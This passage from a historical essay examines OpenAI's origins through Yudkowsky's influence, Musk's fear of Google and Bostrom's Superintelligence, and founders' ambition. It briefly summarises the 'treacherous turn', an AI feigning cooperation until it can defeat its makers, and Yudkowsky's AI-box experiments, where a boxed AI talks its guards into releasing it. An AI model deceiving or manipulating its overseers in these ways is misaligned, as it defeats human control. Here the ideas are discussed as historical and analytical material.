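| 2012 | Various donors | Singularity Institute | A little over $700,000 (estimate) |
| 2013 | Various donors | MIRI | Slightly more than in 2014 |
| 2014 | Various donors | MIRI | $1,237,557 |
| July 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute grants | About $6 million |
| July 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute grants | $1,186,000 |
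| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |

The last two grants came after OpenAI's launch in December 2015 and total about five times what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety before the launch. The Center for Human-Compatible AI was a new research group under Russell. MIRI got much less at first, but by July 2022 it had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017.

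Even the 2015 grants had hardly reached researchers when OpenAI was founded that December. The terms of Musk's gift spread his $6 million evenly over three years, so researchers can have received at most about $3.2 million by then, including everything from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI's backers announced pledges of $1 billion. Effective altruists therefore did not pay for OpenAI's founding, and the largest earlier gift in the table came from Musk, one of OpenAI's founders.

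## The view that Yudkowsky's work led to OpenAI

Effective altruists' money came too late to start OpenAI, but by 2015 Yudkowsky had been writing about AI and making introductions for fifteen years. The main evidence of his influence comes from Altman, who wrote on Twitter on 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman's reasons, in the post as reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), were that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone respectable would discuss AGI, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

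Altman's three claims need different evidence. Whether Yudkowsky interested people in AGI depends on what they read and whom they talked to, and "many of us" could mean OpenAI's founders or a much larger group in Silicon Valley. DeepMind's funding involved a few meetings and a sum of money, so other people can confirm or deny Altman's claim about it. His claim about the decision to start OpenAI is the most important and the vaguest. He may have meant that Yudkowsky's arguments persuaded the founders, or that Yudkowsky had helped to create the rival laboratory that alarmed them. "Critical" might mean that they would not have gone ahead without him, or just that he mattered a good deal.

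The strongest version of this view holds that OpenAI got both its project and its stated reason for pursuing it from Yudkowsky. On this account, he gave one of DeepMind's founders the ambition to build a superintelligence and helped the company find its first large investor. DeepMind's success then drew Musk's and Altman's attention to AGI. Yudkowsky's writing had also convinced a generation of clever young programmers that AGI would be dangerous unless somebody took care to make it safe, and Altman went to some of them for help.

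### A talk, a conference and a party

In *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey traces the route from Yudkowsky to OpenAI through DeepMind. It starts in 2000 with a talk by Yudkowsky that struck Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The Singularity Institute's stated aim at the time was still to bring about superintelligence sooner, so Legg encountered the idea mainly as something to build. Legg has also credited the influence of Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted human-level AI from the growth of computing power. He may well have owed some of his ambition to Yudkowsky, but their argument in 2008 showed that he did not get his method from Yudkowsky.

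Peter Thiel began supporting the institute in 2005, and the first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford the next year. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese history of DeepMind that draws on a documentary and a biography of its co-founder Demis Hassabis, describes the Summit as slightly mystical and somewhat like a gathering of believers. Few people worked on AI then, nearly all of them at universities, and anyone who wanted to start a company to build AGI looked like a crank. At the Summit, such a person could meet others with the same plans, as well as Thiel, a billionaire who was already paying for the event.

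Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Summit in August 2010. According to Hagey, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Cade Metz had reported the same introduction in a 2021 *New York Times* article, which placed it at Thiel's house in San Francisco. In Metz's book *Genius Makers*, published the same year, the founders play a larger part in making the contact. They go to the Summit hoping to reach Thiel, and Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, gets his attention at the party by talking about chess instead of asking for money. Huxiu's account also has Hassabis reaching Thiel through the Summit, but it does not mention Yudkowsky.

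These accounts are compatible, since Hassabis could have planned what to say and still needed an introduction. But they give Yudkowsky different amounts of credit. If the founders had already decided to approach Thiel, they might have reached him some other way, and Yudkowsky perhaps saved them a few months. The institute's contribution is harder to discount than his personal one. It ran the conference that gave two unknown researchers a reason to be in the same house as Thiel, and it had spent years making AGI a familiar subject to him.

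Thiel invested $2.25 million, according to Hagey. Huxiu rounds this to $2.3 million, says it bought nearly half the company, and calls it the most important money of DeepMind's early years, though it was a long shot at the time. In Huxiu's account, Thiel never really believed in AGI and probably invested because he liked bets that other people rejected, such as Musk's rocket company SpaceX. DeepMind asked him for more money after 2012, when neural networks had suddenly become much better at recognising images and AI had grown fashionable. He hesitated, which disappointed Hassabis.

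DeepMind's later investors had less to do with Yudkowsky. In 2013 the company raised $25 million, of which $13.6 million came from Solina Chau, who represented the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing. So Altman was right about DeepMind's first funding round, which almost nobody else would have paid for, but his remark explains little of how DeepMind grew into a company that Google wanted.

### From DeepMind to Altman

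Thiel also introduced Hassabis to Musk, who invested $5 million. According to Huxiu, Musk was already preoccupied with the dangers of AI and wanted responsible people to control it. Hassabis described DeepMind to him as a new Manhattan Project and himself as its Oppenheimer. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $650 million.

Hagey connects Altman to this history through Thiel, who had backed Altman's first venture fund in 2012. The two men talked about DeepMind, and in February 2014, a few weeks after Google bought the company, Altman published a short blog post called "AI". A friend had asked him which technology trend people were wrongly ignoring, and he had answered artificial intelligence. He thought AGI probably would not work, but that if it did, it would be the biggest development in technology ever.

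That post supports the view less than it seems to. Altman wrote about whether AGI was possible and what it might lack, such as creativity or desires of its own, but said very little about danger. The one researcher he cited was Andrew Ng, a Stanford specialist in machine learning, for the idea that a single learning algorithm might account for much of what the brain does. If Yudkowsky did influence Altman through Thiel, Altman took up the excitement about AGI but not the warning. It is also hard to know how much Thiel contributed. Google's purchase was in the newspapers, and Altman, who was about to take over the startup investor Y Combinator, could have heard about it from many people.

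Hagey had to rely on memory for the conversations themselves. Thiel spoke to her directly, and Kirkus Reviews quotes him telling her that people should treat Altman "as more of a messiah figure". By then OpenAI was one of the most famous companies in the world, and Thiel would naturally remember the parts of his discussions with Altman ten years earlier that seemed to lead to it. Hagey also gives Yudkowsky a prominent place from the start, in connection with a warning that Thiel gave Altman in 2023, though that warning was about OpenAI's staff and not its founding.

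The route through DeepMind is still real. Yudkowsky encouraged Legg, the institute brought Thiel and DeepMind's founders together, and OpenAI probably would not have taken the form it did without DeepMind to compete with. But the route also depended on decisions by several other people, hardly any of whom had to agree with Yudkowsky about Friendly AI. Legg thought Yudkowsky's approach would fail, and Thiel seems to have invested as a gamble. By the same reasoning, one could say that Li Ka-shing's investment in DeepMind led to OpenAI.

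### Traces among the founders

There is better evidence for the influence of Yudkowsky's ideas, as opposed to his contacts, among the people Altman gathered in 2015. Before co-founding OpenAI and becoming its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group at the payments company Stripe, where he worked until that year.

In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman gives a different starting point and mentions neither Yudkowsky nor LessWrong. During a gap year before college, he read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and tried to write a chatbot. It could talk convincingly about the weather, but nobody seemed to have a method that would take it further, so he gave up. Turing's paper is therefore enough to explain why Brockman wanted to work on AI.

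Brockman wrote that when he was thinking of leaving Stripe, the one problem he could imagine working on for the rest of his life was "moving humanity to safe human-level AI". In June 2015 he asked Altman what the planned laboratory was for, and Altman replied, "To build safe human-level AI". Brockman immediately decided that he had found his partner. He admired the audacity of aiming at human-level AI at all, but both men had also specified, without being asked, that it should be safe, at a time when most machine learning researchers thought the danger too remote to discuss.

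They could have picked this up in several places, some of them connected to Yudkowsky. After leaving Stripe, Brockman asked two friends in the field, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, what he should read, and got back in touch with two friends from college, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. Christiano and Steinhardt had both written for LessWrong, and in 2013 Christiano had co-written a paper about logic with Yudkowsky that grew out of MIRI's workshops. Amodei, Olah and Christiano then attended the dinner in Menlo Park in the summer of 2015 where Altman, Musk, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed what kind of organisation could best make sure that AI was beneficial. Musk and Sutskever had been in Puerto Rico with Yudkowsky that January.

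Christiano, who had done research with Yudkowsky, was present for the discussion in which the founders decided to start OpenAI. But it would be a mistake to treat him as Yudkowsky's representative.

He disagreed with Yudkowsky about many things, including how much ordinary training methods could do to make AI safe. By 2015, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had brought similar worries to a much larger audience. A founder who spoke of safety might therefore have been thinking of Yudkowsky, of Bostrom, who had learned from Yudkowsky, or of something a friend had said.

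There is one piece of evidence about Altman himself from the months when he was making up his mind. When he published two essays on machine intelligence early in 2015, he thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, for reading drafts. This acknowledgment is modest next to the 2023 post, but in some ways it is better evidence, because Altman wrote it at the time and had no quarrel with anyone at MIRI that could have influenced it.

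### How far to trust Altman's post

When Altman wrote his post, more than seven years after OpenAI's launch, Yudkowsky had become one of the company's harshest critics. Smoking Robot read the post as a retort. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) also suggests that Altman may have been trolling, since he was thanking Yudkowsky for speeding up what Yudkowsky feared. Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize" for it.

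People who repeat Altman's compliment tend to leave out the joke and the word "someday". Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, introduces Yudkowsky as someone Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize. The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* (2025), a review of Hagey's book, goes further and describes him as the reputed founder of the field of AGI. But I. J. Good was writing about an intelligence explosion before Yudkowsky was born.

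Still, Altman's teasing post would have made little sense if Yudkowsky had meant nothing to OpenAI's founders. The claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI deserves less weight, because Altman offered it as an opinion and it would put Yudkowsky ahead of everyone who made neural networks work. The remark about DeepMind is specific, and other people's accounts largely support it, which is some reason to take the remark about OpenAI seriously too.

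Altman also had something to gain from crediting Yudkowsky. If the best-known critic of AGI helped bring it about, his warnings look self-defeating, and OpenAI looks like an heir to the people who worried first. Altman's post is also weak evidence of why Musk, Brockman and Sutskever chose to take part, because he could speak with authority only about his own reasons.

Yudkowsky never worked for OpenAI or sat on its board, and he regards its creation as a disaster. Brockman does not name him among the dinner guests, though there were "a few others". This counts against any suggestion that Yudkowsky helped plan the laboratory or approved of it, but it does not show whether the founders had read him. People often accept a writer's account of a problem and ignore his proposed solution. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky that the first AGI could decide the future might conclude, as he once had, that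 they should build it first and build it well.

Altman made a similar argument in his first known email to Musk about the project, on 25 May 2015. He wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be better for somebody other than Google to get there first. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 case against trying to ban AI research, but an ambitious person can reach this sort of argument independently, and people have made it about many other technologies.

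### What the founding emails leave out

The most serious objection to the view is that the legible passages of the published founding emails never mention Yudkowsky, MIRI or LessWrong. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles messages released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog posts, dating from May 2015 to March 2019, with a few texts from 2022. The emails do mention other people from the same circles. Altman proposed Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer, for a five-person governing board, and cited Thiel as an example of a part-time partner at Y Combinator. Karnofsky appears as "Holden" in a 2017 message about fundraising.

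Yudkowsky's work could have influenced OpenAI's founding without appearing in these messages. Nearly all of them are to, from or about Musk, and they became public because of a dispute over OpenAI's structure and what its founders had promised him. Neither side had much reason to publish an exchange about what someone had read. Many passages are also redacted. The compilation predates the exhibits released in 2026, so it doesn't show whether those mention Yudkowsky.

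The founders also made many of their decisions outside their written correspondence. Musk answered Altman's first email within two hours, with "Probably worth a conversation". The next message in the collection is from 24 June, a month later, and by then Altman had a mission, a spare building in Mountain View, a plan for paying researchers and a list of board members. Anything they said to each other in between is missing from the collection, and that is where one would look for the ideas behind the project.

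Yudkowsky's absence from the emails proves little by itself about his influence. The emails also don't mention Bostrom or *Superintelligence* by name, although Musk and Altman had both publicly recommended the book. They do count against the idea that Altman and Musk were consulting Yudkowsky, or weighing his proposals by name, as they planned the laboratory.

Yudkowsky's vocabulary appears once, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that giving AI away freely might be very dangerous, and sent a link to an essay by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had become known through LessWrong. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Within an hour Sutskever replied with a summary of the essay's argument that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything helps an unscrupulous person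 with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever accepted that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and Musk answered "Yup".

This is nearly the same as the institute's old argument about careless projects, and Sutskever understood it without anyone explaining it to him. But he was describing an article that someone else had sent, after he had already left Google for OpenAI. The exchange shows that OpenAI's leaders were familiar with the rationalists' ideas at the start of 2016, but it doesn't show whether those ideas had brought any of them to OpenAI.

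Altman and Musk did mention DeepMind repeatedly. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" and had been cornering people at a conference. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". If rivalry with DeepMind finally moved OpenAI's founders to act, then Yudkowsky contributed most to OpenAI in 2010, when he helped Legg and Hassabis meet Thiel.

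## The view that Bostrom's book and fear of Google led to OpenAI

Musk explained his fear of Google's AI to a jury in Oakland in April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), he testified that he had once asked his friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI killed everyone, and that Page replied this would be fine as long as the AI survived. Musk said he told Page that this was insane, and Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours his own species. Peter Singer made the word popular in his writing about animals.

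Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk told the jury OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". He had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and his answer was an open-source non-profit.

People who trace OpenAI to fear of Google usually also credit Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which both Musk and Altman publicly recommended. On this view, in which Yudkowsky plays no part, Bostrom persuaded the two men that AI might destroy humanity, Page persuaded Musk that Google would not try hard to prevent this, and they founded OpenAI so that Google would not lead AI development alone.

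The story suited Musk's case, since a laboratory founded as the opposite of Google should not have become a profit-seeking company. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had just lost a power struggle. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reported that Savitt implied in cross-examination that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge. But Musk didn't invent the story for the trial. Fortune (2023) reported that he had told much of it to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023, the year before he sued, though by then ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous without him.

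Musk also testified, "I came up with the idea, the name". In the earliest known message about the project, an email of 25 May 2015, Altman proposes it to Musk and asks what he thinks. They may have discussed it earlier, but nothing in the published correspondence supports Musk's claim to have thought of it first.

### The quarrel with Page

Page seems never to have described the quarrel in public, so the best check on Musk's account comes from other people who heard it. One was Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had just chosen the winners of research grants funded by Musk. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes a party that Musk and his wife gave in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015, where Musk and Page argued into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened.

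Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos. He said the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop or enslave them. He thought life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and he worried that paranoia about AI would delay this or lead to a military takeover of the technology. Musk kept asking how he could be so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused him of being "specieist".

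*Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* report by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), who spoke to two of the guests, gives a similar account of the evening. In their version, Page also predicted that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. Musk later called the insult "the last straw".

These accounts confirm that Page used the word, but he doesn't say in either of them that human extinction would be fine. Tegmark remembered an optimist who thought that a disaster was very unlikely. The prediction that the best intelligence would win is closer to what Musk described, but Page could have predicted that without being indifferent to who lost. In 2014 Page had said that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called a worthy goal. Someone who didn't care whether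 humanity survived is unlikely to have said that. Page may have been blunter in private, or Musk may have remembered what Page's view seemed to imply as something Page said.

Tegmark was not neutral, since he shared Musk's worries and his institute had accepted Musk's money. But he also liked Page, and he published his account seven years before the lawsuit.

The date is a bigger problem for Musk's story. On 24 June 2015 Altman sent him a plan for the laboratory, and Musk replied "Agree on all" the same day. The party in Napa came more than three weeks later, so the conversation Tegmark heard there cannot be the reason OpenAI exists, though it may have made Musk more determined by the time of the dinner in Menlo Park.

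Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk puts the quarrel at a birthday celebration in 2013, which would solve the problem. But the party in Napa was also for Musk's birthday, so Isaacson may have put the right party in the wrong year. Or the two men may have had the same argument several times. Musk often slept at Page's house and told Carlson that they talked there late at night about AI safety. The Ringer (2026), whose reporter Katie Baker was in the courtroom, reports that Musk placed the exchange at the house. Baker found his account so muddled that she doubted she would have followed it without already knowing the story.

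Musk's fear of what Page might build is easier to establish than the insult. Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, published in May 2015, reported that he believed Page might naively be working on "some evil AI". An excerpt from Isaacson's book in Time adds that Musk heard late in 2013 of Google's plan to buy DeepMind and tried to raise money with his friend Luke Nosek to stop it. The two spent an hour on Skype with Demis Hassabis during a party in Los Angeles, and Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Isaacson wrote this a decade later, but it is consistent with what Vance published before OpenAI existed.

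Musk also had commercial reasons to worry. He testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Metz and colleagues also thought he was angry at losing DeepMind, in which he had invested to stay close to the technology. DeepMind's founders had made Google accept an independent board to oversee any AGI that DeepMind built. Musk and Page both attended the board's first meeting on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk was planning a rival to DeepMind at the time.

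### What Bostrom argued, and what he took from Yudkowsky

Musk was afraid of AI before he could have read Bostrom's book. Over lunch at SpaceX in about 2012, he told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists and destroy them too. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had never thought of that and was speechless. Hassabis already knew Yudkowsky, who had introduced him to Thiel, so Yudkowsky may have indirectly influenced the warning.

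*Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. In early August Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The book became a bestseller, although *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 profile of Bostrom in The New Yorker, calls it a "dense meditation".

Bostrom first asks how quickly a machine might overtake people. He treats the speed at which its intelligence grows as a fraction:

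rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Once the machine can do much of the work, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. Growth then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Nobody knew how to measure either quantity, so the formula is a way of organising the question. It allows for a slow takeoff as well as a hard one.

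If one AI project got far enough ahead of the others, it could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it dominate the world. The outcome would then depend on the AI's goals, and Bostrom agrees with Yudkowsky that intelligence does not by itself give an AI good goals. Whatever its goals, an AI would have reason to cooperate while it was weak, and it could turn on its makers once they were unable to stop it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

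Much of this came from Yudkowsky or from long discussion with his circle. Bostrom reprints Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI has laboratories make proteins to order, and he examines coherent extrapolated volition at length. He had also been writing about existential risk and superintelligence for more than a decade, and Yudkowsky had learned from him. Bostrom did not present the subject as his own discovery. In *A Difficult Topic* (Bostrom, 2015), he complained that many senior intellectuals had not heard of "the recent body of thinking" about superintelligence.

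Bostrom presented these ideas more systematically and cautiously, and his standing as an Oxford professor made it easier for someone like Altman to cite them without seeming odd. He also wrote much more than Yudkowsky had about rivalry between projects. He argued that if several projects race to be first, each has a reason to put less effort into safety, especially when the race is close. Bostrom preferred collaboration, and proposed that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

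Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who had long argued with Yudkowsky, thought Bostrom wanted something stricter. His review article *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015), which shares the book's title, describes Bostrom as favouring heavy regulation and perhaps limiting advanced AI to a small group of government-approved researchers. This overstates how decided Bostrom was. Still, it is hard to read his book as advice to start another laboratory and race the leader, so if Musk and Altman got their fear from Bostrom, they got that plan from somewhere else.

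### Altman's essays on machine intelligence

Bostrom's influence on Altman is clearer. In February 2014, before the book came out, Altman wrote about AI but said very little about danger. A year later, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic.

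Altman's argument is close to Bostrom's. A machine could kill everyone without being evil if it was pursuing some other goal and needed the resources that people use, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands without wishing them harm. Most programs are written to optimize something, and as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory Altman had learned that they often do it in ways nobody predicted. He thought that survival would be a useful step towards many goals, even if no programmer asked for it. Progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", though it might also be so gradual that people barely noticed. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept that such a machine would be very dangerous and then assume that it would never arrive or was definitely far away.

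Altman proposed remedies in a second essay, which a later forum post, *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, reprints with the first. He wanted every government to regulate the development of superhuman AI, with a new agency doing so in the United States. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network and get a person's approval for each round of self-improvement. Built-in rules would require the first superhuman AI to do no harm to humanity, detect other such machines but do nothing about them, and otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build any of these rules into a machine, and he asked for plenty of money for safety research.

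The second essay shows signs of Yudkowsky's influence, although Altman does not name him. Altman doubted that his safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link, and he referred readers to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments". In 2002 Yudkowsky had played an imprisoned AI in typed conversations and persuaded two people to let it out, though both had resolved to keep it locked up. Altman also wrote that what happened with the first superhuman AI would be very important, which is a milder form of one of Yudkowsky's main claims.

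Altman's remedies are much less like Yudkowsky's. Altman's rules for the first superhuman AI come close to the unbreakable laws that Yudkowsky had expected legislators to demand when he rejected regulation.

Altman thanked seven people at the end of the second essay for reading drafts of both. Besides Muehlhauser, they included Karnofsky and "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)". Others were Altman's colleagues at Y Combinator and Patrick Collison, who ran Stripe, where Brockman still worked. Three of the seven had close ties to MIRI or Open Philanthropy.

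This proves that Altman was in touch with the head of Yudkowsky's institute, and with the man who would decide how much Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk, about three months before he proposed the laboratory to Musk. The connection did not depend on Thiel or DeepMind. But the evidence does not prove that these readers gave Altman his ideas, since someone who reads a draft may make only small corrections or disagree with all of it. Nor does it prove that he discussed a laboratory with any of them.

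Altman described one effect the readers had on him. He had planned to write only the second essay, about what to do, but when he showed drafts to a few people "it became clear" that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. He did not say who had needed the explanation, but it was probably not Muehlhauser, who had spent years explaining the danger to others. The thanks are therefore good evidence of contact and weaker evidence of influence. Amodei may be an exception, since Altman's word "especially" suggests that he did more than the rest. Amodei was also at the dinner in Menlo Park that summer.

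Neither essay mentions Google. Altman refers to software that had learned to beat people at video games it had never seen, which is what DeepMind was famous for. But he offers it as a sign of progress and doesn't name the company. He worries about people who might misuse AI to attack financial markets or air traffic control, and about machines that might act unpredictably. He doesn't discuss the possibility that a respectable American company might gain too much power. He even suggests that people might be able to make superhuman AI "a descendent of humanity", an idea that Page would have liked.

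### An AI nobody controls and an AI one company controls

OpenAI's founders had two fears that are easily confused. They feared an AI that nobody could control, which might kill everyone whatever its makers intended. They also feared an AI that obeyed its owner, if that owner was a single person or a single company such as Google. Their writings from 2015 to 2018 differ on which fear comes first.

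| Date | Document | Main fear | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Altman's two essays | An AI nobody controls | Machines might wipe people out through indifference |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman to Musk | An AI one company controls | "someone other than Google" should build it first |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman to Musk | An AI one company controls | AI for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement" |
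| 22 February 2016 | Musk to Brockman | An AI one company controls | DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" |
| 27 April 2016 | Musk to an aide, in answer to a journalist | An AI one company controls | Power should not belong to "any one company or person" |
| 20 September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman to Musk and Altman | An AI one company or person controls | "AGI dictatorship" |
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman to Musk, on safety | An AI nobody controls | "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" |

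Altman expresses both fears in his email of 25 May, but uses them differently. His opening question, whether anyone can stop humanity from developing AI, makes sense only if AI might be terrible. But he gives no reason to think that a group other than Google would build a safer machine. Instead he proposes that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, while its researchers earned startup-like pay. Using a non-profit would settle who owns the technology but would not by itself make it controllable, though Altman also promises to support all regulation.

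Altman was also writing to Musk, whose fear of Google was known to readers of Vance's new biography. He may have mentioned Google because it alarmed him, or because he knew it would interest Musk. The change from his essays to the email, in less than three months, fits either explanation. He was certainly still talking about extinction. Wright (2026), in *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies*, recalls that shortly before Altman co-founded OpenAI, he said AI could "lead to the end of the world".

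Musk's remarks of February 2016 are harder to classify. He guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and three days later he told Brockman that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. He feared that one mind would rule the world, which could mean a machine that had escaped its makers or one that served them. But he responded by offering researchers more money so that OpenAI would win instead of DeepMind.

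Two months later, a columnist asked Musk for his reaction to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called such fears hysterical. Musk answered that people should approach AI with caution and make sure that its power was widely distributed. "That is why we created OpenAI," he wrote. He did not mention Page or extinction. This reply is better evidence of his motives than his testimony, because he wrote it less than five months after the launch and years before any lawsuit.

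Altman had been less clear at the launch. According to Elektor's *OpenAI*, he told the journalist Steven Levy that everyone should have free use of AI, and that he did not want one entity "a million times more powerful than any human". He could have meant a company with an AI or the AI itself. Giving everyone the technology could plausibly protect against a powerful company, but it is much less obvious that it would protect against a machine that no one can control.

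By September 2017 the founders had begun to fear that one of them might gain sole control of AGI. They were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Sutskever wrote to him and Altman, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". OpenAI's goal, he wrote, was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, so they thought it was a bad idea to give Musk the same opportunity. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough.

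Neither Hassabis nor Musk could have become a dictator through an AGI that didn't obey him, and Yudkowsky's central argument was that nobody knew how to build one that would. Nobody therefore needs to fear an AGI dictator until someone has solved a large part of the Friendly AI problem, at least enough to make an AI obey somebody. Founders who had fully accepted this argument would have worried less about who built AGI first and more about whether anyone's AGI would obey.

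Yudkowsky considered who would benefit from AI. In coherent extrapolated volition, he tried to guard against selfish owners by choosing the machine's goal, while OpenAI's founders tried to do so through a non-profit, a board and competition with Google.

Competition can make accidents more likely. Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), which someone sent to Musk soon after OpenAI's launch, includes a fable about a cheap nuclear device that usually blows up half the planet if the builder makes a mistake. The authorities send instructions to every household in the world so that no country has a monopoly on the device, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. The policy would have been sensible if monopoly had been the only danger.

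Musk connected the fear of human extinction with the fear of Google. He reasoned that if AI might kill everyone, and Page, who had most of the talent and computers, refused to worry about it, then Google's lead was itself a danger to humanity. He told Isaacson he had said to Page that nobody would have needed a "countervailing force" if Page had not been so "cavalier about AI safety". This is a coherent reason to fear Google in particular, and it explains how an argument about human extinction could lead to a decision about who should own AI.

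But a second laboratory helps only if it develops the technology first and is more careful, or if it changes how the first one behaves. Otherwise two groups are building dangerous AI, each with a reason to hurry, which is the situation Bostrom had warned about. Musk now accepts part of this argument. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, and that it had ended up accelerating the race he hoped to slow.

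Evidence from the time best supports fear of Google as a motive, at least for Musk. This fear appears in Vance's biography, published before the founding, in Altman's first email about the project, and in Musk's explanation a few months after the launch. Bostrom's book probably did more to change Altman's mind than Musk's, and it conveyed much of Yudkowsky's thinking to him. If Google had not bought DeepMind, Altman might still have written his two essays, but Musk probably would not have paid for a laboratory.

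## The view that research ambition led to OpenAI and safety was its appeal

On a less flattering account, ambition led researchers to leave good jobs for OpenAI, and led Altman to want a laboratory when he already ran Y Combinator. Neural networks had begun to work very well, few people knew how to build them, and anyone who hired enough of those people might make history. Fear of Google helps to explain why Musk paid for OpenAI, but not why Altman and the researchers joined him. Talk of safety helped to recruit researchers, raise money and win outsiders' trust, and on this account that was its main purpose.

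Karen Hao comes closest to this view in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI. She began reporting on AI in 2018, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* counts her among the few journalists who got inside the company. Metz and colleagues made a similar point in 2023, noting the paradox that the people who worried most loudly about AI were also among the most eager to build it and profit from it.

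Hao is less cynical than some people who cite her. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she speaks of "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley, and people in such movements usually mean what they say. Warwick, reviewing her book, read it as a story of "idealism gone to seed", in which profit gradually became the stronger motive.

Her most pointed suggestion about how Altman won Musk over comes in the book's opening, published separately as *Book excerpt* (Hao, 2025). Musk likes Altman because they seem to agree about developing AI carefully, but Hao adds that Musk later suspected Altman had "mirrored" everything he had ever said on the subject to gain his trust. Altman had reason to want Musk's trust. He often said that Musk had been a childhood hero, and after Musk showed him around SpaceX's rocket factory, he wrote that he had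 seen "the benchmark for what conviction looks like".

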